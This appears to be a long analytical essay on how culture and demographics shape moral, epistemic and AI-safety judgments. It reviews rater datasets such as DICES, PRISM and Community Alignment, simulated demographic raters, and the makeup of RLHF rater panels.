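This explanation also fits some of the variation within morality. Parents and religious leaders say a lot about sex and marriage, where countries differ most, and very little about dilemmas involving runaway boxcars. It may also explain an exception among the findings on knowledge, the South American belief that only a shaman can know the future, which adults presumably teach.

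But teaching alone can't make cultures differ, because different cultures may teach the same thing. Parents everywhere presumably tell their children not to steal. One of Knobe's own examples also fits his hypothesis poorly. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students in the United States and Singapore whether two people who disagree about the morality of an act can both be right. In both countries, students were more willing to say so when the two people came from different cultures. Knobe notes that Western culture openly promotes relativism, the view that there is no objective truth about such questions. If explicit teaching makes cultures differ, one might have expected the American and Singaporean students to differ.

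Disagreement could also cause the talk. Parents may talk to their children about sex and religion because they know that other people hold different views. Laws and religious institutions might also produce both the disagreement and the talk.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure teaching directly. They could choose forty questions, half moral and half epistemic, and record how often parents in several countries discuss each one and what they say. They could then ask other adults in those countries the same questions. If Knobe is right, countries should differ most on questions that parents discuss often and answer differently from one country to another. Whether a question is moral should matter little once researchers account for this teaching.

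The most informative test would compare moral questions that nobody discusses with epistemic questions that parents do discuss, such as whether hearing a rumour is enough to know something. If countries still differed more on the moral questions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Testing children of different ages would help establish the direction of cause. If teaching creates the differences, young children in different countries should give similar answers and grow apart as they get older, but only on the questions that adults discuss. Some existing evidence fits the second part of this prediction, that answers stay similar on questions adults don't discuss. Alan Leslie and colleagues told young children about Andy, who brings home a frog and doesn't care how his friend Janine will feel about it. By the age of four, when children could first grasp that Andy didn't care, they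 were more inclined to say that he upset her intentionally than that he made her happy intentionally. Adults show the same asymmetry, and the children are unlikely to have been taught it. To see whether taught views diverge, researchers would need to follow children in several cultures.

### Making the comparison fair

Without such a study, one has to compare results that researchers obtained in different ways. Nationality explained about 2% of the variation in answers to the zebra story and about 11% of the variation in German and Chinese answers to the switch case. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is for yes-or-no answers and the second is for an assumed underlying degree of approval. The table gives both measures for each question, for groups of equal size.

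| Question | Countries | Percentage agreeing | Approximate *d* | Share of variance, yes-or-no answers | Share of variance, underlying scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike knows it is a zebra | India, United States | 56%, 42% | 0.4 | 2% | 3% |
| Flip the switch | Germany, China | 82%, 58% | 0.7 | 7% | 11% |
| Push the man | Vietnam, China | 66%, 32% | 0.9 | 12% | 16% |

The moral gaps are still larger, but the choice of countries may explain this. Awad and colleagues' study covered 42 countries, and the moral examples come from those that stood out. The replication of the zebra experiment compared India and the United States, which were chosen in advance. If national averages follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of 42 countries averages almost four times the gap between two picked at random. That could account for the whole difference between 0.4 and 0.9.

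Some group differences in judgments about knowledge are also larger than the one on the zebra story. The difference between Americans and Koreans on the case of Abigail's zebra beside a farm implies a *d* of at least 0.6, close to the difference between Germany and China on the switch case.

Participants' answers can depend as much on the story they read as on their country. In one story, John has heard only that a man called Gödel proved a famous theorem. In fact Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the credit. In 2004, Machery and colleagues asked participants whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole the credit. Western participants were divided, while a strong majority of Asian participants chose the man who proved it.

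Noah van Dongen and colleagues later pooled the studies on this topic. Knobe's analysis of their data shows a much smaller difference between Western and Asian participants on the Gödel story than in 2004. With other stories, the difference sometimes disappeared or reversed. Across all the stories, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers were of the kind that, in the Gödel story, takes the name to refer to the man who stole the credit. A researcher who compared one story about names with one about morality could have reached almost any conclusion about which varies more, depending on the stories chosen. The same is true of stories about knowledge.

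Moral and epistemic questions are also chosen for different reasons. Opinion surveys ask about abortion and divorce partly because these issues divide the public, while epistemologists use Gettier cases because they expect everyone to give the same answer. This selection would make people's moral views look more varied than their views about knowledge even if they were not.

Translation also complicates the comparison, because a word for "wrong" may suggest illegality in one language and bad manners in another, just as the Korean verb for "know" can also mean "believe". Testing everyone in English wouldn't solve the problem. Albert Costa and colleagues found that people judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language.

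Even a perfect translation may not measure the same thing in every group. Psychologists call a questionnaire measurement invariant when people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Suppose two groups care equally about purity, averaging 3 on a five-point scale, and a questionnaire measures this by asking about disgusting food. A simple model treats each answer as a starting level plus a weight multiplied by the person's concern for purity:

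- In the first group, the average answer is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9.
- In the second, whose members are more squeamish about food, it is 1.0 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4.

The researchers would report a half-point gap in concern for purity that does not exist. Zakharin and Bates gave this kind of explanation for the gender gap on purity that disappeared when they used a revised questionnaire.

Researchers can compare averages only if the weights and starting levels are the same in each group. The factor analysis of Iranian and American ratings could show only that the weights were similar. To check starting levels, researchers must ask several questions about the same attitude. Many studies of knowledge use one or two stories, so researchers can't do this check.

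Moral judgments probably do vary more than epistemic intuitions, but the evidence comes mainly from questions about sex, the family and the ending of life. Even a quarter of the 3.8 gap between the Netherlands and Pakistan would be more than twice the gap on the zebra story. There is only weak evidence that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas vary more than judgments of knowledge.

### How steady one person's judgments are

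Differences between groups look less impressive if rewording a question changes the answers as much. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the safer programme's outcome was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as "400 people will die", only 22% did. Presumably, at least half of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version. The share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

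*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. Where different people read the two versions, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, about the size of the gender gap in willingness to sacrifice. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature, and adjusting for them lowered the estimate to 0.22.

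Over four fifths of the effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of story came from the disease problem or a variant of it, so it is uncertain how much wording changes judgments of, say, lying or adultery. Some critics deny that the two versions of the problem are equivalent, since a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. McDonald and colleagues also point out that an average can't show whether a few people change their minds a great deal or many people change slightly.

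Framing creates no gap between groups if all of them read the same version. But a translator who turned "will be saved" into "will not die" might create a cultural difference by accident. Stories about knowledge may carry a similar risk, as Kim and Yuan found when they added a few words to the story about the secretary. It is not clear which kind of judgment is more sensitive to wording.

People may also change their answers to the same question. There was no overall change in Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman's eight-year study, but individuals could still have changed their answers. If 60 out of 100 people approve of a sacrifice and 15 later switch in each direction, the number who approve is still 60.

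Such switching makes gaps between groups look smaller because it adds to the spread of answers within each group. If people's answers to the same question on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation in answers is temporary, and a measured *d* of 0.4 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.6 in lasting views. An equal gap in lasting views would therefore look smaller for knowledge than for morality if people are less consistent about knowledge. Researchers could correct for this by asking everyone both kinds of question twice.

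### Whether moral questions have objective answers

People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about whether this is an objective fact. James Beebe and colleagues surveyed 893 people about this in 2015. Knobe cites the result as evidence that such intuitions are alike across cultures. Stich and Machery object that he leaves out a significant effect of age, and they also list the study as finding differences by gender and culture. Neither Knobe nor Stich and Machery say how large the differences were.

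*Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative to a person's or group's standards, and that relativist answers are more common in recent studies. People are much more likely to call a moral claim objective if they think most of their society agrees with it.

This makes cultural comparisons hard to interpret. If people in one country say that whether divorce is wrong is an objective matter and people in another say it is relative, both groups may still have the same idea of objectivity. Their answers could differ only because the first group live among people who agree about divorce.

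Moss and colleagues propose that people use these answers to show whether they will tolerate disagreement. Their participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and objectivists as more serious about morality. When asked to give answers that would impress someone, participants adjusted them according to whether that person shared their moral views. But telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people perceive relativists and objectivists, but not good evidence that wanting to make a good impression affects answers in ordinary surveys.

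Moss and colleagues also report a challenge to Sarkissian's findings, which Knobe used as an example of a pattern shared by Americans and Singaporeans. In 2021, Sousa and colleagues found that participants assume people from distant cultures don't fully understand the act in question. If that explains the students' answers, students in both countries share an assumption about people from distant cultures, not a belief that moral truth is relative.

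## Whether raters' demographics predict how they rate AI responses

Few of the AI responses that raters compare involve a question as divisive as whether abortion is justifiable. Raters more often judge whether a reply is rude, unsafe or unhelpful, and people who disagree about abortion may agree on most of those judgments. For years it was hard to check whether they did, because research teams and developers typically paid for three to five ratings of each item and kept only the majority answer.

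Several teams have since published data sets that link each rater's answers to the rater's background. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of a chatbot's replies. POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) and D3CODE (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 2024) contain ratings of text that people wrote, such as emails and online comments. For PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed people's choices between responses and then built the Community Alignment data set. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two actions was better in everyday dilemmas.

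| Data set | Raters | Items | Main finding about groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 173 in the US and India, 123 more in the US | 990 and 350 chatbot conversations | Race and gender matter mainly in combination |
| POPQUORN | 1,484 in the US | Comments, emails and two other tasks, 45,000 judgments | Background affects ratings, including education |
| D3CODE | Over 4,000 in 21 countries | 4,554 online comments | Regions differ, partly because moral concerns differ |
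| PRISM | 1,500 from 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | The best-rated model depends on who rates |
| Community Alignment (survey) | 15,000 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 60 prompts with four responses each | People within every country disagree widely |
| Behavioural dispositions | 550, mostly in the US and England | 2,262 dilemmas | Average choices are similar across groups |

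### Safety ratings of a chatbot's replies

For DICES, people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 or 24 questions about its last reply in each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe".

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answers cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. At those rates, a majority vote of three Black raters would label the reply unsafe about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three white raters.

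The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups plausible here, but one example can't show how common such gaps are. With so few raters, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 50 conversations on which the groups didn't really differ, and Homan and colleagues had 350 conversations to choose from.

They therefore analysed all the ratings together with a multilevel model. It gives each rater a baseline strictness and each conversation a baseline level of danger, and estimates what race, gender, age and education add. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two together did. Among white and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among East Asian raters they reported fewer. East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe. Comparing all the women with all the men would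 not have shown these differences, because they partly cancel out.

Some of these estimates are based on very few people. The sample had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, and the finding that Indigenous raters are especially sensitive to harmful content comes from ten people. The paper is also inconsistent about age. In the text, each older generation gave 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

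One could use the same analysis to argue that demographics explain almost nothing or a great deal. Baselines for each rater and each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics, together with the batch in which a conversation was rated, raised this only to 60.4%. The increase was bound to be small because the raters' baselines already reflect differences between groups. If South Asian women are stricter than other raters, for example, each woman's own baseline includes that strictness, which leaves little for demographics to explain.

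Without the baselines, demographics and batch together accounted for 28.1%. Demographics' share must be much smaller, because batch was associated with larger differences than any demographic characteristic was. The batch differences are also hard to interpret. The estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first batch to 11% in the last, while white raters' answers changed little. Homan and colleagues describe this as heightened sensitivity to the later conversations. But the last batch also had different raters, all of whom lived in the United States, whereas many of the earlier raters lived in India.

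Another limitation of Homan and colleagues' model is that it let the effect of race vary with how harmful a conversation was, but not with its topic. If Black raters judged conversations about racism differently from white raters and judged everything else the same way, the estimated effect of race would be small because the model would average that difference over all the conversations.

Training may matter as much as background. Safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of them. In nearly all of these, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have been applying a policy while the raters were giving their own opinions.

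### Offensive comments and polite emails

For POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens recruited a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. The participants rated how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, and did two other language tasks. Pei and Jurgens found that participants' backgrounds affected their answers, and that one influence was education, which earlier researchers had largely ignored.

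A statistically significant effect can be small. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) calculated how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, using POPQUORN and a similar dataset of ratings of how intimate tweets are. The table converts these differences to points on a five-point scale.

| Judgment | Black minus white | Asian minus white | Women minus men |
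|---|---|---|---|
| How offensive a comment is | +0.28 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| How polite an email is | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| How intimate a tweet is | +0.17 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

The largest gap is about a quarter of a point, and men and women rate offensiveness almost the same. One might have expected women to take more offence on others' behalf, because they score higher than men on concern about harm.

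An average can also hide disagreement about a single text. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a profane comment about politicians who make laws about women's bodies. All four men who rated it chose the second or third point on the scale. Of the four women, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. The men's and women's averages are identical. Four raters of each gender are too few to show that women are more divided than men about such comments, but if they are, a table of averages could not show it.

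Davani and colleagues also gave D3CODE's raters a questionnaire on moral foundations to learn why people from different countries disagree about what is offensive. Ratings differed substantially between the study's eight world regions. Concerns about care and purity accounted for part of the difference, which suggests that people in some regions take more offence partly because more of them hold these concerns strongly.

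If this is right, a Brazilian and an Indian who both care a lot about purity may rate comments more alike than two Brazilians who differ in how much they care about it. The evidence is only correlational, though. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, and they would appear both more morally concerned and more easily offended. The comments were also all in English, a second language for many of the raters.

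### Which chatbot people like best

PRISM comes closest to the way developers collect preference data. Participants chose what to talk about, saw replies from several unnamed models and scored them. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models differed between regions of the world.

The researchers also simulated panels of different sizes and compositions. Each panel picked the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that model suited the wider population. The winning model depended on who was on the panel, and a narrow panel could leave people outside it with a model they liked less.

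But different panels can pick different models even if no group differs from any other. Suppose two models' true average scores are 70 and 69 out of 100, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25. If 100 people score both models, and each person's two scores are unrelated, the worse model will get the higher average about 39% of the time. With 21 models, several of them probably close in quality, the ranking will inevitably vary somewhat from panel to panel. To show that groups have different preferences, researchers would have to find that the ranking changes more between groups than between random samples of the same size from one group.

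Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, so differences between groups' ratings may also reflect what they chose to discuss. Women were more likely than men to bring up gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and people over 55 were more likely than those under 25 to ask about elections and travel. If a model gives good travel advice, older people may prefer it because they ask about travel more often, even if their values are the same as everyone else's.

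### Why similar responses hide disagreement

Raters can reveal a preference only if the responses they compare differ on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to mention faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If every candidate reply is secular, religious and secular raters will choose between them on other grounds, such as warmth or clarity.

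The Bradley-Terry model shows why no amount of such data would help. In this model, the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores, as 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). Suppose raters score each response on clarity, but religious raters add 2 points if it mentions faith and secular raters subtract 2. Suppose also that one response is 1 point clearer than the other.

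- If neither response mentions faith, the gap is 1 for everyone, and about 73% of both groups choose the clearer response.
- If only the clearer response mentions faith, the gap is 1 + 2 = 3 for religious raters and 1 − 2 = −1 for secular raters. About 95% of the first group and 27% of the second choose it.

In the first case, the bonus does not affect the gap, so a developer could collect a million comparisons and still conclude that the two groups want the same thing.

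Zhang and colleagues compared the responses people choose with those models normally write. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from tradition and religion to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For each of 60 ordinary requests, such as help with writing or travel, the researchers prepared two responses at opposite ends of one dimension, a balanced response, and a model's normal response. YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples in five countries, and each person chose a favourite response to 20 of the requests.

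People's choices varied in every direction within each country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model outputs. Responses in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and some models produced more traditional responses in Hindi.

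The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person answered only about seven questions on each dimension, and Zhang and colleagues did not count those where the person chose the model's normal response. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically score about 0.15 away from the centre of the 0-to-1 scale. The models' scores average about three times as many requests, so chance affects them less.

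The lack of variety in the models' responses doesn't depend on the survey. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from the same model to the same request, the four included a traditional one only 15% of the time, on average. Making the models' word choice more random didn't help, because different wording can express the same values. But when they asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

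PRISM has the same problem. Its responses came from 21 different models, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded preferences from them. They therefore used the more varied responses for Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. An earlier finding that groups prefer the same responses may only mean that the responses were too similar for the groups to disagree about.

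### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters to choose between two opposed courses of action. In one dilemma, a manager who is frightened of layoffs wonders whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Nine in ten raters thought it better to hide the fear. The researchers built each dilemma around one of four traits (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness) and counted how often raters chose the action that expressed that trait.

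The rates were similar across demographic groups. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time, and men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

Taubenfeld and colleagues say this suggests that preferences are fairly stable across demographic groups, but the averages can't establish that. If 80% of young people favoured the empathetic action in a dilemma about a friend and 20% did in a dilemma about a boss, while older people did the reverse, both groups would choose empathy 50% of the time but disagree sharply about both dilemmas. Only ten people rated each dilemma, too few to compare groups on any particular one. Almost all the raters also came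 from two countries with much in common.

### A group's average and its members

A real difference between groups may still be of little use for predicting what one person will say. Inferring a member's behaviour from the group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. In the lynching example, someone who guessed that every Black rater said "unsafe" and no white rater did would be wrong about 16 of the 48 people, compared with 23 for someone who ignored race and guessed "unsafe" for everyone. A third of the guesses based on race are therefore wrong, even in an example that Homan and colleagues picked because the groups differed so much.

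On most items, knowing a rater's group would not change the best guess about her rating. If 40% of one group and 30% of another call a reply unsafe, the best guess for a member of either group is that she does not call it unsafe. A real difference between groups therefore makes these guesses more accurate only when the majorities of the groups give different answers.

Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improve predictions of how individuals rate toxic comments. They took a model that learned each rater's habits from her earlier answers, then added components for groups such as women or older people. The added components did not significantly improve its predictions. Homan and colleagues similarly found only a small increase, from 58.8% to 60.4%. Both results may have the same explanation, that a rater's earlier answers already reflect whatever she shares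 with her group.

A fairer test would predict the answers of people whose rating habits the model hasn't learned. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models on raters' demographic profiles in five tasks. Predictions improved, but mostly because the models had learned to recognise individual raters by their profiles. They concluded that the models had learned little about how demographics relate to ratings. In the part of the data that Occhipinti and colleagues reused, gender, age, race and education combine into 144 possible profiles, and each task has between 237 and 483 raters. Many profiles must therefore belong to only one or two people, which makes those raters easy to recognise.

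Other factors may matter more than demographics. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites a study by Shayan Alipour and colleagues in which a rater's general sensitivity and the difficulty of the text explained more of the variation than demographics did.

This is strong evidence against using demographics to predict individuals' ratings, but a panel's composition can still matter. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer a certain response. Predicting a person's choice from their group would be right 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Yet a majority of a panel of 101 people drawn at random from the first group would favour the response about 98% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of the same size from the second. Pooling raters averages out the differences between individuals within a group, but leaves the difference between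 groups.

### Simulated raters

Recruiting people from every group is slow and expensive, so a developer might fill gaps in a panel by prompting a model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this demographic prompting with 23 openly available models. They compared the distribution of a model's answers on the five-point scale with that of the real group's answers, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

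When the prompt included no demographic profile, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile often worsened this imbalance instead of correcting it in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. For ratings of offensiveness, adding a Black profile worsened the match with real Black raters by 0.074 on average, equivalent to moving about 30% of the models' answers one step further from those raters' answers.

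The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On average, Black raters rated offensiveness 0.21 points higher than raters overall, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.32 points. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.16 points. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes about who takes offence, an explanation that fits these figures well.

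Profiles did bring the models' politeness ratings closer to people's, but apparently by luck. The models had been rating emails as much less polite than people did, and almost any profile raised their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the profiled group differed from the average.

In versions of the models without instruction tuning, profiles helped on average for every group. This suggests that the tuning causes the problem, though these versions also matched people less well to begin with. Profiles did not help larger models more than smaller ones.

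Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested every combination of demographic characteristics in prompts to five smaller models. Prompts with one to three characteristics gave the best results, and prompts with the full profile never did. On toxic comments, for example, including sexual orientation and politics in the prompt raised one model's agreement with human raters from 0.276 to 0.323, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

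Part of this pattern comes from testing so many profiles. Eight characteristics can form 255 combinations, and the best one will usually beat a prompt with no profile even if profiles are useless. The full profile is only one of the 255, so it was unlikely to be the best. But the full profile also significantly worsened agreement on toxic comments for most of the models, which the number of combinations can't explain. And on politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

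In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the people whom models resemble least when given no profile. They compared four small models with D3CODE's raters and concluded that the models least resemble men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Usually, about 22% of these men were among the quarter of raters most similar to a model, compared with about 29% of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania.

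This finding is less secure than the one about prompting. The percentages barely changed between models, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of a bias that all the models absorbed from similar training data. Their measure could equally reflect how these groups use a rating scale and have little to do with the models. When they built the measure from the same comments that the people had rated, the young African men were the least similar group for only two of the four models. For another model, 27% of them were among the most similar raters.

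Simulated panels would also be too uniform. Taubenfeld and colleagues put their dilemmas to 25 models, including leading commercial ones. Where people were evenly divided, a model asked repeatedly still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, and ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time.

The studies of demographic prompting used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial systems might do better. A developer would still need real raters from a group to check whether the simulated ones resembled them, so it could not check the simulation of a group missing from the panel.

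### Where groups differ most

Demographic groups differ most clearly in how they rate content about themselves. According to Homan and colleagues' summary of a study by Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022), raters' backgrounds and attitudes were associated with whether they found anti-Black social media posts offensive, but less so with how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African American English. In a study of 17,280 raters, Deepak Kumar and colleagues (2021) found that LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call posts toxic. The gap in ratings of the lynching conversation fits the same pattern.

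Groups probably also differ over responses that express religious or traditional values, since countries differ so much on these values in opinion surveys. There is less evidence from AI responses, because models seldom express such values unless asked. Zhang and colleagues' survey shows that people disagree about such responses, but most of the disagreement is within countries.

Differences between demographic groups look smallest for the politeness of emails and for everyday advice, though the figures on advice are averages over many dilemmas. The comparison between posts, emails and dilemmas is also indirect, because different people rated each.

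DICES would allow a better test of whether groups disagree mainly about content that concerns them. The same 104 people rated all 350 conversations. About 22% of the conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender, and experts judged more than 40% to be benign. If groups do disagree mainly about content that concerns them, the gap between Black and white raters' scores should be wide in the 77 or so conversations about race and close to zero in the benign ones. An average over all 350 would then make raters' race look unimportant, even though the choice of raters could determine how a chatbot learns to talk about racism.

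## Who sits on rater panels, and what sampling and weighting can correct

The people who rate responses for AI developers are rarely a sample of any population. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

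*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of its contractors answered. Fourteen were under 35, none was over 64, and 17 had a degree. By nationality, 17% were American, 22% were Filipino, and 22% were from Bangladesh, which is in South Asia, although the paper describes the contractors as coming mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Over 96% of the prompts they worked on were in English.

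Pairs of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but very different panels could produce that rate. One possibility is a panel with a clear majority in every comparison, where 84% of contractors favour the same response. Another is a panel where everyone agrees in 45% of comparisons and splits evenly in the rest, leaving more than half of the comparisons with no majority.

OpenAI also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. This is good evidence that the results didn't depend on which contractors OpenAI happened to use, though it is weak evidence about people who would never take such a job.

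### Other early panels

The table compares InstructGPT's contractors with three other panels. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, describes the panel Anthropic used in 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives the figures for the panel for Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT.

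| Panel | Where raters came from | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mainly the Philippines, Bangladesh and the US | 50% male, 44% female | About three quarters under 35 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | US only, 68% White | About even | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Sparrow | UK only, 81% White | 54% female | 3% aged 65 or over |
| OpenAssistant | Worldwide volunteers | 89% male | Median 26 |

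OpenAssistant had over 13,500 contributors, hundreds of times as many as InstructGPT, but its panel was probably the least balanced by gender. The project began in the English-speaking open-source community, and it also gathered many Spanish messages because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning publicised it. A few enthusiasts contributed a large share of the data. The figures for gender and age are uncertain because they come from 270 people, about 2% of the contributors, who answered a survey on the project's chat server.

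Recruitment limits who sits on a panel. Raters need internet access, free time and usually good English, and whether the pay is worth their while depends on where they live. Researchers who recruit for diversity face some of the same limits. All of PRISM's participants spoke English, for example, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

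How raters are hired can also change the makeup of a panel, even if no one decides whose values it should represent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported that the raters for its earlier work on summaries were more likely to be White and American. Two years later, about half of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey identified as Southeast Asian.

### Screening and guidelines

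OpenAI screened applicants for the job of rating InstructGPT's responses partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Both groups labelled texts for sensitive content, such as toxic or political remarks, and ranked responses. The cutoff was about 75% agreement on each task, though the researchers did not apply it rigidly. They also scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

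A test like this can remove careless applicants, but it can also remove people who disagree with the researchers. Suppose a fifth of applicants come from a community with different ideas about what is offensive. They agree with the researchers on 68% of texts on average, while other applicants agree on 85%. If the test has 40 texts and the pass mark is 30, about 22% of the first group will pass, compared with 97% of the others. The community would supply only about two members of a panel of 40, even though nobody asked applicants where they came from.

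OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. It said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. This may help find knowledgeable raters, but someone who can recognise an insult to a community may not share its views.

It is unclear what the screening achieved. OpenAI also hired a comparison group from the same vendors without screening, and these unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did (77.3% against 72.6%). Perhaps the screening selected people who noticed more problems and so had more to disagree about. High agreement does not show that a panel is representative, since a panel of like-minded people would agree even more often.

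Once raters are chosen, guidelines restrict how they may judge. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. Given a dangerous request, a rater who followed both sets of instructions might prefer a detailed answer during training and a refusal during evaluation, even though her own views had not changed.

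Anthropic took a looser approach in 2022. According to Chalkidis, it did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to get more varied data. But Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that project managers or the client who ordered the data often choose which values to prioritise. In those cases, switching to more representative raters would change the data less than one might expect, because the new raters would apply the same instructions.

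### What developers disclose now

Developers published much more about their raters in 2022 than they do now. Chalkidis examined the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and scored how fully each document answered ten questions, including how the company chose and trained its raters. Only the early papers on GPT, Claude and Llama scored well. In 2023, Meta described a multi-stage test for the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but did not say how many raters it had or who they were. The later documents contain almost nothing about raters.

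Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers "virtually stopped" reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022, but they cite Chalkidis for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. His survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it can't show whether companies have become more open since then.

One reason for the silence may be that people now do less of the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles for a model to follow. A model then uses those principles to produce or judge responses, and its output replaces some of the raters' choices. Anthropic drew some of Claude's principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Meta said that most of Llama 3's training data after the initial stage came from models.

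Companies may still use human panels. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it hires people through outside platforms for tasks that include choosing between responses. Journalists have also reported since 2023 that companies outsource this work, mainly to poorer countries. But the latest documents that Chalkidis examined for Claude and GPT do not explain whether or how the companies use human ratings.

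There is even less evidence on how far specialists have replaced general raters. The switch could matter, since Google's safety experts and ordinary raters reached different verdicts on about a third of the DICES conversations. Written principles don't avoid the selection problem either, because the people who write them also have to be chosen, and they may be a smaller group than any of the early panels.

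### Weighting a panel

Pollsters correct unbalanced samples by post-stratification, which means counting each group in proportion to its share of the population. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit raters by quota, record their backgrounds, and then use post-stratification to correct any remaining imbalance.

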